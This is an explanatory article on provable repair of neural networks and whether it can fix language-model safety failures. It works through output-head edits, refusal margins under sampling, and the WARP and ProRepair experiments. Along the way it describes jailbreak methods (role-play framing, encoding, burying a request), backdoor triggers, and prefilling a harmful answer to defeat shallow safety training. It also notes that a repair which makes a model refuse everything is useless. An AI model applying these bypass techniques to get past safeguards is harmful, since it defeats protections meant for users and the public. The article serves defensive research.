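# Can guaranteed repair fix the safety failures of deployed language models?

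## Safety failures, and what a guaranteed repair promises

Guaranteed repair, which most of the literature calls "provable repair", is a family of methods for correcting a neural network after training. An engineer finds inputs on which the network fails and specifies requirements for its outputs on those inputs. An algorithm then changes the network, usually by adjusting some of its weights (the numbers set during training), and the result comes with a proof that the new network meets those requirements. Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers and for small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and extended them to language models in 2026.

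Developers of language models patch safety failures with further training, filters and other measures, and they test whether these fixes work. A proof that a repair works is attractive because people who exploit such failures look for inputs that the tests missed. But the value of a proof depends on which inputs it covers and what it guarantees about the output, both of which are hard to specify for a system that writes text.

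### How a language model writes a response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A decoding procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text until the procedure picks a special end token.

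Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through one step with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The scores, or logits, are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

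The model's layers condense the text so far into one vector h, the hidden state. A final weight matrix W, the output head, has one row of weights W_t for each token t, and the logit of t is W_t · h. The margin of token a over token b is the difference between their logits, (W_a − W_b) · h. In the example, "all" has a margin of 0.3 over "the".

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. It is deterministic, so the same prompt gives the same response every time, but the text tends to be generic and repetitive, and Jurafsky and Martin report that in practice most systems sample instead. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would follow the prefix about one time in three. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The program divides all logits by the temperature before applying softmax. The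 probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, and it falls to 0.27 at 10, close to an even draw among the four words. The odds between any two tokens are e raised to the power of their margin divided by the temperature. A positive margin ensures that greedy decoding prefers the higher-scoring token, but it only makes that token more likely under sampling because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, every other token keeps some positive probability.

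### The failures at issue

A chatbot learns to decline certain requests largely in the last stage of its training, when the model receives a request with two continuations, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money. The accepted continuation is a refusal, a response that declines to help, and it states that embezzling is a felony. The rejected one opens with advice about fake expense reports. The two continuations differ from the first token onward.

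Sometimes a model answers a question it should refuse, even when the user asks it directly, perhaps because training never covered that subject or phrasing. Other failures come from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user might present the embezzlement question as research for a villain's monologue, encode it, or bury it under pages of unrelated instructions, and the model then gives the advice about expense reports.

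In other cases the user has asked for nothing harmful. In *FORGE*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to repair language models that behave normally on the vast majority of inputs but continue some innocuous mentions of a demographic group with toxic text. An attacker can also plant a harmful behavior during training. This is called a backdoor, and it appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat backdoors in image classifiers as one of the defects that repair should correct.

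These failures differ in how much the engineer knows about the inputs that cause them, which matters because a guaranteed repair has to start from a list or description of inputs. When the model fails to refuse a prompt, she has that prompt. After a jailbreak she also has one prompt, but she wants to block every disguised version of the same request, and nobody can list those. With a backdoor, she may have neither the trigger nor a single example of the behavior.

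### What counts as a guaranteed repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) introduced the general form of the problem in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Given a network N, a set X of inputs and a condition P on outputs, the task is to find a network N′ such that N′(x) satisfies P for every x in X. Together, X and P form the specification. For an image classifier, P is usually the condition that the right label gets a higher score than any other label, which can be written as a few linear inequalities on the output.

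For a language model, x is a prompt, and N′(x) can be the vector of logits for the next token or the whole response under greedy decoding. If the system samples, N′(x) is a probability distribution over responses, and P has to put a limit on a probability.

The definition allows a model that refuses every request, since such a model satisfies any specification of the form "refuse on X". A usable repair must also leave the rest of the network's behavior mostly unchanged. An engineer can add constraints that preserve the outputs on a protected set of inputs, in which case the proof also covers preservation, but only on that set. Or she can keep the change to the weights small and measure the collateral damage afterwards. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) defines two measurements that carry no proven guarantee. Drawdown is the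 accuracy of N minus the accuracy of N′ on a set of inputs that represent what the network already did well. Generalization is the gain in accuracy on inputs that resemble those in X but do not belong to it.

If X is a short list and the network is deterministic, anyone can prove that a repair worked by running N′ on each item. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, therefore counts even ordinary fine-tuning (continued training on a small set of examples) as provable repair, provided that it runs until the network classifies every image on the list correctly. Fine-tuning may never reach that point. The more mathematical methods add a reliable way of finding N′ and some control over how far it departs from N. In many cases they can also establish that no edit of the kind they allow would work.

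### Points, regions and every possible input

Guarantees vary greatly in strength with the size of X, the set of inputs they cover. A point guarantee covers a finite list of inputs. One version of FORGE gives a point guarantee for language models by editing only the output head. At a position where the model has generated a toxic token, FORGE lists a few toxic candidates and picks a safe token s from the model's other likely continuations. It then solves for a new output head W′ such that (W′_s − W′_t) · h is at least 0.1 for every toxic token t on the list, where h is the hidden state at that position. The inequality holds exactly because no nonlinear operation follows the output head.

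The inequality also holds only for that h, so it does not cover the different hidden state that a reworded prompt produces. It was designed for greedy decoding, so at temperature 1, a margin of 0.1 makes the safe token only about 1.1 times as likely as a toxic one.

A region guarantee covers all of the infinitely many points in a bounded set around given inputs. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtains one for transformers that classify text, the type of network on which current language models are built. After the repair, the correct label for each corrected sentence scores higher than any other label by some margin m. The paper also computes a bound L on how fast the label scores can change with distance from the vector that represents the sentence just before the repaired layer. Over a distance r, no score can change by more than L times r, so the margin shrinks by at most 2L times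 r. Every vector within a radius smaller than m/(2L) therefore gets the same label. This guarantee applies to a ball of vectors and does not establish how many actual sentences fall inside it.

A global guarantee covers every possible input, and some global guarantees are almost trivial to obtain for language models. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a common filter that sets the logits of unwanted tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly 0. If an engineer does this to one chosen token at every step, no prompt can make the system produce that token, under either greedy decoding or sampling. Grammar-constrained decoding, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists among the standard strategies, similarly admits only tokens that keep the output valid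 under a formal grammar, such as that of a data format.

Banning a token doesn't stop a model from giving the same advice about expense reports in other words, and it also blocks every innocent use of the token. The guarantees that cover all inputs are easy to state because they concern the form of the output. People usually want a guarantee about content that holds for all inputs, as in the June 2026 demand for a jailbreak-proof Claude Fable 5, and banning tokens doesn't help with that.

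### Checking, estimating and scoring

Verification is the technique most closely related to repair. It tries to prove or disprove that a network satisfies a specification, without changing the network. Ma and colleagues distinguish complete from incomplete verifiers. Complete verifiers give a definite yes or no if they have enough time, but the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all cases quickly, and these tools only handle networks of hundreds of neurons. Incomplete verifiers handle around 100,000 neurons. They replace each nonlinear unit with a pair of straight lines that enclose its behavior, and pass the resulting bounds from layer to layer. These bounds are loose, so an incomplete verifier may fail to prove something true. Many repair methods use a verifier. They change the network, check it, and change it again if the check fails.

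A statistical estimate can put an upper bound on how often a model fails, but it doesn't rule out failures. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's real traffic and finds that none produces a harmful response. The tester can then be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful responses in that traffic is below about 0.1 percent. This is useful to know, but it assumes that future prompts come from the same population, and someone trying to break the model chooses prompts because they are unlike the ordinary ones.

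The evidence for most published repairs of larger models comes from test scores. *RepTran* (2026) presents a search-based method for repairing transformers that classify images, and reports how many faulty outputs it fixes and how many correct ones it breaks (below 5.7 percent). *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) scores repaired language models by perplexity and by the toxicity of their output on test prompts, including 50 that consistently draw toxic text from several models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

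FORGE proves that its inequalities hold for the few dozen prompts used in the repair. It also reports reductions in gender bias of 70.4 to 99.5 percent across five models, measured on 1,886 other prompts that the proof does not cover. These reductions suggest that the repair works well beyond the prompts used to make it, which is probably the more important result in practice.

### Soundness, completeness, minimality and locality

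*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) proposes properties that a repair method should have, four of which recur throughout the field.

A method is sound if every repaired network it returns satisfies the specification. It is complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists. The word "guaranteed" properly refers to soundness, and a sound method may still return no repair. Nawas and colleagues say that their method is sound but not complete.

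Minimality means making the smallest possible change, but researchers measure that change differently. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimize the change in the weights of a single layer, while Fu and Li minimize the largest difference between the old and new outputs over the whole input domain. Fu and Li argue that the change in weights is a poor measure of the change in behavior, because altering even one weight can shift the output everywhere.

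Locality, the requirement that a repair leave behavior unchanged away from the repaired inputs, makes it harder for the repair to generalize to similar inputs. Ma and colleagues measured this tradeoff by repairing a network that reads handwritten digits, using 100 corrupted images at a time, over 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and motion blur. Fu and Li's extremely local method left accuracy on clean digits at exactly 96.29 percent but raised accuracy on other corrupted digits only from 75.26 to 75.39 percent, so it fixed little beyond the images it was given. The method that Ma and colleagues propose lowered accuracy on clean digits by 0.69 percentage points and raised accuracy on other corrupted digits to 88.08 percent. The same tradeoff applies to repairing a jailbreak. A perfectly local repair stops the prompt that was found and hardly any other, while a repair that also stops similar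 prompts will affect some harmless ones.

### Where the methods come from

The early work concerned networks built from ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear: it divides the space of inputs into polytopes, regions with flat sides, and computes a linear function on each. This makes the network unusually easy to reason about exactly, but repair is still hard. Changing a weight both moves the borders between regions and changes the function inside them, so the output changes in jumps. Finding the right change is NP-hard even when the repair is limited to one layer.

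Sotoudeh and Thakur got around this by splitting the network into two copies. One copy stays frozen and determines which units are active. The other computes the values, and only its weights may change. Because the repair can't change which units are active, the output depends linearly on changes to any one layer, so finding the smallest repair is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

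The paper's toy network has one input and one output. It returns −0.5 at input 0.5 and −1 at input 1.5, but the specification requires a value between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Changing three weights by Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ makes the outputs −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄. The smallest total change that meets both requirements is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0.

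Guaranteed repair of a finite list of points works with any type of unit. Repairing polytopes requires a piecewise-linear network, because only in such a network does checking a finite number of key points guarantee the result for all the points in between. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the example of a clear image and a foggy version of it. The straight line between them contains every intermediate amount of fog, and one repair can cover the entire line. Their tools for finding the linear pieces handled lines and planes, which cover far less than a full neighborhood of an image.

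Fu and Li objected that splitting the network makes its function discontinuous and that the repair still changes outputs far from the faulty input. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network. The patch consists of a linear correction and a second part that equals 1 on the faulty linear piece and drops quickly to 0 outside it. In their example, the output must stay between 0 and 2 for all inputs in the unit square, but the network returns 2.6 at the point (0.9, 0.9). On the piece containing this point, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding the correction −½x₁ − ½x₂ lowers the value there to 1.7 and the maximum over the whole piece to exactly 2. The proof covers every point of the piece, including faulty inputs that nobody had found.

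Researchers later designed methods to cover larger regions without adding parts to the network. APRNN, by Tao and colleagues, uses constraints for every corner of the region. The number of corners doubles with each dimension, so a 16-dimensional box has 65,536. Ma and colleagues report that one repair of that size took over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory.

ProRepair, which Ma and colleagues published in November 2025, repairs a region without using its corners. It searches the region for the input that violates the condition most, and adjusts the early layers until the output for that input satisfies the condition. Then it uses a verifier to bound the output over the whole region. If the bounds do not prove the condition, it splits the region in two along the dimension that contributes most to the uncertainty and repeats the process. It is sound because it returns a network only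 when every part has passed, but it is not complete because it gives up when the number of parts exceeds a budget.

The main test used 36 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, all of which violated the same safety property. ProRepair fixed all 36, in 4.4 seconds on average, while APRNN, the best earlier method, fixed 8. Ma and colleagues call the property "global" because it is not tied to the neighborhood of any one input, but it covers only a bounded box of inputs, so the result is a region guarantee. The training and test data for these networks are not public, so the comparison covers the number of successful repairs and the number of parts each one needed, but not how well the repairs preserved the networks' other advice.

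Most of these region methods depend on pieces of input space where the network is exactly linear. A transformer has no such pieces, because its attention layers multiply quantities that depend on the input and then apply softmax to the products. ProRepair does not need linear pieces, but its bounds loosen as networks grow. The bounds also describe a box of continuous numbers, whereas a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, each of which the model represents as a long vector.

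For this reason, guaranteed repair of transformers has been limited to layers near the output. Nawas and colleagues, working with image classifiers, edit only the last layer, where the scores are linear in the weights, so repairing a list of inputs can be written directly as a linear program. They repaired 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds, with a drawdown of 0.12 percent. In a language model, the corresponding layer is the output head.

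## Forcing a refusal at a chosen prompt

Suppose a model answers a prompt that it should refuse, and the engineer wants its response to begin with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". The output head is the easiest place to make this change because it comes last, so editing it doesn't change the hidden state h. Some models, such as GPT-2, also use the output head's matrix to represent the input tokens, so the engineer must first give the output head its own copy, or the edit will change h too.

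### A refusal as a linear inequality

Since h is a list of known numbers, the logit W_Sorry · h is a linear function of the entries in the row W_Sorry. The requirement that "Sorry" lead another token t by a margin m becomes

(W_Sorry − W_t) · h ≥ m,

which is a linear inequality in the weights. There is one such inequality for every other token in the vocabulary. Many edits satisfy them all, and the engineer wants the smallest. If she measures the size of an edit by the sum of its squared changes, she has a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. This one is convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently.

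The problem shrinks further if she edits only the row for "Sorry". The logits of all other tokens then stay where they were, and the inequalities collapse into one: the new logit of "Sorry" must exceed the highest of the others by m. If it has to rise by an amount s to get there, the smallest edit adds

δ = (s / ‖h‖²) h

to the row, where ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared entries of h. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,000 numbers, the whole output head has 200 million weights and the single row has 4,000. Nawas and colleagues used the same idea on image classifiers, where they edited only the rows for labels that occur in the repair set (the inputs whose behavior must change). For 700 images, this cut the solving time from 28,115 seconds to 261, with similar side effects.

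The formula for δ implies that the edit also changes the "Sorry" logit of every other prompt by s(h · h′)/‖h‖², where h′ is that prompt's hidden state. The more h′ points in the same direction as h, the more the edit pushes the model toward refusal, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

The choice of token matters too. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at 91 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refuses, and 87 of the refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Forcing the first token, "I", would achieve little because many helpful answers also begin with it. A token such as "Sorry" is a better target because it rarely begins anything except an apology or a refusal.

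### A worked example

In a small example, a model has two-dimensional hidden states and only two tokens. The row for "Sure" is (1, 1) and the row for "Sorry" is (0.5, 0.5). The prompt that the model should refuse has the hidden state h = (1, 2), so "Sure" gets a logit of 3 and "Sorry" gets 1.5. The engineer requires "Sorry" to lead by 1, so its logit must rise by 2.5. Since ‖h‖² = 5, the smallest edit to the "Sorry" row is (2.5/5)(1, 2) = (0.5, 1). The new row is (1, 1.5), and the new logit is 4.

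A harmless prompt has the hidden state (2, 1). Before the edit, the model answered it, because the logit was 3 for "Sure" and 1.5 for "Sorry". The edit raises the logit of "Sorry" to 3.5, so the model now refuses this prompt too. The rows for "Sorry" and "Sure" now differ by (0, 0.5), so the repaired model refuses every prompt whose hidden state has a positive second coordinate.

To prevent this, the engineer puts the harmless prompt in the protected set and requires "Sure" to keep a lead of 0.5 there. An edit (a, b) must now satisfy two inequalities:

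- a + 2b ≥ 2.5, so that the model refuses the harmful prompt
- 2a + b ≤ 1, so that it still answers the harmless one

The unprotected edit (0.5, 1) violates the second inequality. The smallest edit that satisfies both inequalities is (−1/6, 4/3), which meets each one exactly and is about 20 percent larger than the unprotected edit.

Suppose someone rewords the harmful request, and the new version has the hidden state (1.5, 1). The unprotected edit also makes the model refuse this version, because "Sorry" scores 3 and "Sure" scores 2.5. With the protected edit, "Sorry" scores only 2.33, so the model answers.

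| Prompt | Hidden state | "Sure" | "Sorry" before repair | "Sorry", unprotected edit | "Sorry", protected edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the repair set | (1, 2) | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmful, reworded | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.33 |

The engineer can add the reworded prompt to the repair set and solve again. If that prompt must also have a margin of 1, the smallest edit is (−2.5, 6), almost five times the size of the previous one, because it has to separate two hidden states that lie close together. It also makes the model refuse a harmless prompt at (2, 1.2), which the protected edit left alone. That prompt now scores 3.8 for "Sorry" and 3.2 for "Sure".

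Which edit is smallest depends on how she measures size. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimize either the sum of the absolute changes, instead of the sum of their squares, or the largest absolute change. Both measures turn the task into a linear program. By the sum of absolute changes, the smallest unprotected edit in the example is (0, 1.25). With that edit, the model still answers the harmless prompt at (2, 1), but only by luck, because none of the constraints covered that prompt.

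### What a margin is worth when the model samples

Under sampling, a margin only limits how often the model begins with something other than "Sorry". Suppose that "Sorry" leads each of the other V − 1 tokens by at least m. At temperature T, each of those tokens is at most e^(−m/T) times as likely as "Sorry". All the probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of "Sorry" is at least

1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−m/T)).

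In the example, with two tokens and a margin of 1, this comes to 73 percent at temperature 1. Real vocabularies are much larger, and with 50,000 tokens, a margin of 0.1 (the value used in FORGE) guarantees a probability of only about 1 in 45,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a uniform draw. Guaranteeing 99 percent requires a margin of about 15.4, or 30.8 at temperature 2.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the other tokens tie for second place. Usually most of the vocabulary scores far below the leaders, so the true probability is much higher than the bound, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless it uses the actual logits. Requiring a larger margin also makes the edit larger. In the example, raising the required margin from 1 to 15.4 makes the unprotected edit nearly seven times as large, and its effect on other prompts grows in the same proportion.

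Common decoding settings considerably reduce the margin needed. Qwen2.5, for example, comes with a top-k setting of 20, which discards all but the 20 highest-scoring tokens before the draw. A margin of 7.5 is then enough to give "Sorry" a 99 percent chance. The model's top-p setting of 0.8 keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8. If "Sorry" alone reaches 0.8, the program always picks it. When the program applies the top-k cut first, a margin of 4.3 guarantees this. The guarantee therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the weights, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can change those settings.

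Even if a repaired model has a 99 percent chance of opening with the refusal, a user who asks ten times has an almost 10 percent chance of getting a different opening at least once, assuming independent draws. Howard and colleagues measured a similar effect in seven unrepaired models. They took prompts that the models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 1. Depending on the model, between 3 and 17 percent of the prompts got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 15 to 38 percent.

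Howard and colleagues propose a way around this problem. The system first decodes a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, and keep matching as the text grows, it returns the greedy response. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples as usual, which adds 2 to 4 percent to the median response time. With this check, a repair would only have to produce the refusal under greedy decoding, where a small margin is enough. Howard and colleagues describe the protection as empirical, not formally guaranteed, and at temperature 1 between 1 and 10 percent of the prompts still got a non-refusal within ten samples. Most of the refusals that the check missed used wording not on the list. Such misses are easier to avoid for a repaired prompt, because the engineer chose the refusal's opening and can add it to the list.

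Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable either. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts five times through each of four models at temperature 0. On 5 to 12 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed between refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Some of these changes came from the model that judged the responses, but Larsen attributes others to rounding in the graphics processor, where the order of operations can vary between runs. A margin protects against this only if it is larger than the rounding error. The number format bfloat16, which many language models use, represents values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so a margin of 0.1 between two logits of that size can vanish.

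### WARP: repairing a layer before the last

The most detailed test of this approach on text is the set of WARP experiments that Hsu and colleagues published in April 2026. They used two small transformer classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT, which assign labels to texts. One task was to decide whether a review is positive or negative, and the other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The failures were adversarial examples, which are texts altered with typos, synonyms or irrelevant additions until the classifier mislabels them.

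The last layer of such a classifier has only one row of weights per label, which here means two rows of 768 numbers. WARP edits the layer before it, a 768 by 768 weight matrix, to have more weights to adjust when looking for a solution. However, a nonlinear function now separates the edited weights from the label scores, so the margins are no longer linear in those weights.

WARP deals with this by linearization, which replaces the nonlinear function with its tangent at the current weights. It solves the resulting quadratic program, applies the edit and repeats. A single unit shows why one round may not be enough. BERT uses the function tanh, which equals 0.76 at an input of 1 and has a slope of 0.42 there. According to the tangent, raising the output by 0.2 requires raising the input by 0.2/0.42 ≈ 0.48. But tanh flattens as the input grows, so the output rises by only 0.14. The next round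 starts from the new point and makes up most of the shortfall.

In each round, the program looks for a small edit that gives every repair input a margin of at least 1 and keeps a margin of at least 0.3 on every protected input. The protection requirements are hard constraints, but a repair input may fall short of its margin, which adds a penalty to the objective. WARP stops when every repair input has its full margin in the actual network, computed without approximation. This took four to six rounds in the main experiments, and about half a minute for DistilBERT on reviews.

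For that experiment, the repair set had 108 altered texts and the protected set had 800 ordinary reviews. Hsu and colleagues tested the result on 1,207 other altered texts and 2,000 other reviews. They compared WARP with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and with LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a low-rank change. They applied LoRA to the same layer that WARP edits.

| DistilBERT on reviews | Repair set | Protected set | Unseen attacks | Other reviews |
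|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.6% | 98.1% | 22.3% | 98.2% |
| LoRA | 75.9% | 99.0% | 56.7% | 97.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 99.5% | 50.2% | 93.6% |
| WARP | 100% | 100% | 69.0% | 91.4% |

WARP fixed all 108 repair inputs and did best on unseen attacks by a wide margin, but it was the worst of the three on ordinary reviews, with 91.4 percent accuracy. Before the repair, WARP briefly fine-tunes the model on eight examples to make the chosen layer more responsive. The test set contains only reviews that this tuned model classified correctly, so the drop from 100 to 91.4 percent means that the repair itself broke about 172 of 2,000 correct answers.

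BERT's results on reviews were similar. Accuracy on unseen attacks rose from 23.2 to 64.7 percent, compared with 60.0 for LoRA, and accuracy on other reviews fell from 98.5 to 92.7. The results on the sentence-pair task were much weaker. Accuracy on unseen attacks rose from 37.4 to 44.1 percent for DistilBERT and from 39.3 to 47.9 for BERT, both still below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs dropped by 15.4 and 12.8 points, respectively. The repair sets for this task were smaller, with about 50 inputs, which probably explains part of the difference.

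Hsu and colleagues also varied the size of the protected set, and the results follow the same pattern as the two-token example. With 2,400 protected reviews instead of 800, DistilBERT's accuracy rose to 95.8 percent on other reviews but fell to 64.3 percent on unseen attacks. With 50 protected reviews, its accuracy was 52.9 percent on other reviews and 76.9 percent on unseen attacks.

With no protected reviews, accuracy on unseen attacks reached 79.5 percent, the highest figure of all, but accuracy on other reviews was 0.8 percent. Random guessing would have scored about 50. Reversing every answer from the tuned model, which was right on 20.9 percent of the unseen attacks, would give almost the same results, 79.1 percent on those attacks and 0 percent on the other reviews. The easiest way to correct 108 wrong labels was apparently to flip nearly all labels. The classifier met every constraint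 but was as useless as a chatbot that refuses every request.

A larger repair set helps against unseen attacks. DistilBERT scored 33.2 percent on them with 10 repair inputs and 51.0 percent with 25. But each addition lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, which was 97.9 percent with 10 repair inputs.

### The certified radius

WARP also gives each repaired input a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably cannot change. In the two-token example, the exact distance is the margin divided by the length of the difference between the two rows. After the unprotected edit, the rows differ by (0, 0.5), so the radius around (1, 2) is 1/0.5 = 2. The harmless prompt is 1.41 away, within this radius, so the model had to refuse it. The protected edit shrinks the radius to 0.94, so the reworded prompt, which is 1.12 away, falls outside it.

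The median radius also fell in DistilBERT, from 1.057 without a protected set to 0.211 with 800 protected reviews and 0.138 with 2,400. A large certified region isn't necessarily good, since it may contain inputs that should have a different label.

WARP can't calculate the exact distance because of the nonlinear function, so it uses the bound m/(2L). Here m is the margin, and L is the product of the largest factors by which the edited layer and the last layer can stretch a vector. The bound is safe but very conservative. On the review task, Hsu and colleagues drew random vectors at increasing distances from each repaired input. No label changed within the certified radius, and a typical input kept its label up to about 25 times that radius in DistilBERT and 400 times in BERT.

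All these distances are between hidden states, and WARP does not limit how far a typo or a synonym can move a hidden state. In the DistilBERT tests, the unseen attacks were a median of 36.9 radii from the nearest repaired input, and only 5 of the 1,207 were within 20 radii. So although the tests showed a rise from 22.3 to 69.0 percent, the certificate covers almost none of that improvement.

### What the solver adds to tuning and checking

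If a fine-tuned model passes on every input in a finite list, it has the same guarantee on those inputs as a model repaired by a solver. Full fine-tuning got 100 percent of the repair set right in all four WARP experiments. WARP itself relies on running the real network on the repair inputs.

The protected inputs show why this check is necessary. The quadratic program required a margin of 0.3 on all 800 protected reviews, but only 786 had it in the repaired BERT. The other 14 kept their labels with slightly smaller margins, because the program used a tangent approximation of the network. Repairs of the output head avoid this error, but solvers meet their constraints only to within a small numerical tolerance, so it makes sense to run the final model there too.

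The solver gives the engineer more control over how the model passes. She can require a particular margin on each input, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only pushes the scores in the right direction. She can also require the protected inputs to stay correct. In the DistilBERT experiment on reviews, full fine-tuning trained on the same 800 protected reviews and still got 4 of them wrong, while LoRA got 8 wrong and WARP got none wrong. But an engineer using ordinary fine-tuning could check margins and protected inputs after each round and continue until everything passes, although LoRA didn't reach that point on any of the four repair sets.

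It is harder to tell how much the solver reduces collateral damage, because most comparisons change more than the solver. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer while the solver edits only one, so a difference between their results might not be due to the solver. Nawas and colleagues separated the two effects by fine-tuning only the last layer of an image classifier and comparing the result with a linear program for the same layer. On 2,000 images, full fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 76.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning the last layer lowered it by 0.22 points and the linear program by 0.01, so almost all of the improvement came from leaving the other layers unchanged.

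The gap between tuning and solving grew with the size of the repair set. At 10,000 images, tuning the last layer did 3.24 points of damage and solving did 0.02. But tuning gained more on similar images outside the repair set, 36.2 points against 31.7 for the solver. The trade-off was reversed in the WARP experiments on reviews, where the solver generalized better than either kind of tuning but did more damage to ordinary inputs. Both patterns probably depend on the layer, the margins and the size of the protected set rather than on solving itself.

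Nawas and colleagues also combined the two methods, running one pass of tuning and then the linear program, and got most of the benefits of both. Hsu and colleagues report that the combination doesn't work for text classifiers, where the solver's edit destroyed the generalization gained from tuning.

When fine-tuning fails, the engineer doesn't know whether to train for longer, change the settings or give up. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, "cannot disprove the existence of a better solution". A solver can prove that no edit satisfies the constraints. Suppose that in the two-token example the model must refuse at (1, 2) and answer at (0.5, 1). The second hidden state is half the first, so the lead of "Sorry" there is always half as large and has the same sign. No edit to the output head can meet both requirements, and the solver reports that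 the constraints are infeasible.

Such conflicts are rare when the model is large and the list is short. If none of the listed hidden states is a weighted sum of the others, an edit to the "Sorry" row can give that token any logit on each of them, so a solution exists. Hidden states with thousands of dimensions normally satisfy this condition for a few dozen prompts, and FORGE's solver never reported a conflict. The solution may still require a very large edit, as with the reworded prompt in the example.

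Some conflicts disappear when the engineer allows a wider range of edits. On the sentence-pair task, WARP could not meet its constraints for BERT when it limited the edit to one direction in the layer's output, but it fixed all 50 repair inputs when it allowed two.

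## From one token to a whole response

A model that must begin with "Sorry" can still comply with a harmful request. When a user asks how to embezzle money, it might write "Sorry to hear that your boss underpays you" and then recommend fake expense reports. The inequality on the first token doesn't constrain the second, which the model computes from a new hidden state.

### Guaranteeing a whole sentence

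With an edit to the output head, the engineer can extend the guarantee to a complete refusal if she fixes its wording. Suppose that "Sorry, I can't help with that." takes ten tokens, including the end token. She appends these tokens to the prompt, runs the model once and records the hidden state at each position. The hidden state h_k at the kth position depends only on the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of the sentence, and an edit to the output head doesn't change it. If W_k is the row for the kth token of the sentence and W_t is the row for any other token t, she can require

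(W_k − W_t) · h_k ≥ m

at all ten positions, and every one of these inequalities is linear in the weights. Together they force greedy decoding to produce the sentence. The first position yields "Sorry", so the text at the second position is what she assumed, so the second position yields the comma, and so on until the end token.

The guarantee still covers only one prompt, and it requires ten times as many inequalities. The edit may also have to change the rows for "I", "help" and the comma, which occur in almost every text. But the edit only has to correct the positions where the model would otherwise write a different token. After "Sorry, I can't", most chatbots would finish the refusal without any repair.

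Under sampling, a guarantee weakens with every token it covers. If each of the ten tokens has a 99 percent chance of being sampled, the whole sentence has about a 90 percent chance. To reach 99 percent for the sentence, each token needs about 99.9 percent. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that requires a worst-case margin of 17.7, compared with 15.4 for a single token at 99 percent. The model may still refuse in other words, but the proof doesn't cover that.

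### How far the opening of a refusal carries

Whether the later tokens need a guarantee depends on what models do after they begin to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this on base models, which have had no safety training. They wrote the first words of each response, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue. The table gives the share of 330 harmful instructions that led to a harmful response.

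| Opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions of both models gave no harmful responses after either opening. A repair that guarantees the opening of a refusal would therefore usually produce a complete refusal, and it makes sense to guarantee several tokens rather than one.

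The same experiments revealed a weakness in safety training. A base model can already continue a refusal, so training can make it look safe by changing little more than the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues found that the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models along harmful answers differed much more at the first few positions than later. When they prefilled the opening of a harmful answer instead of a refusal, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the opening grew longer.

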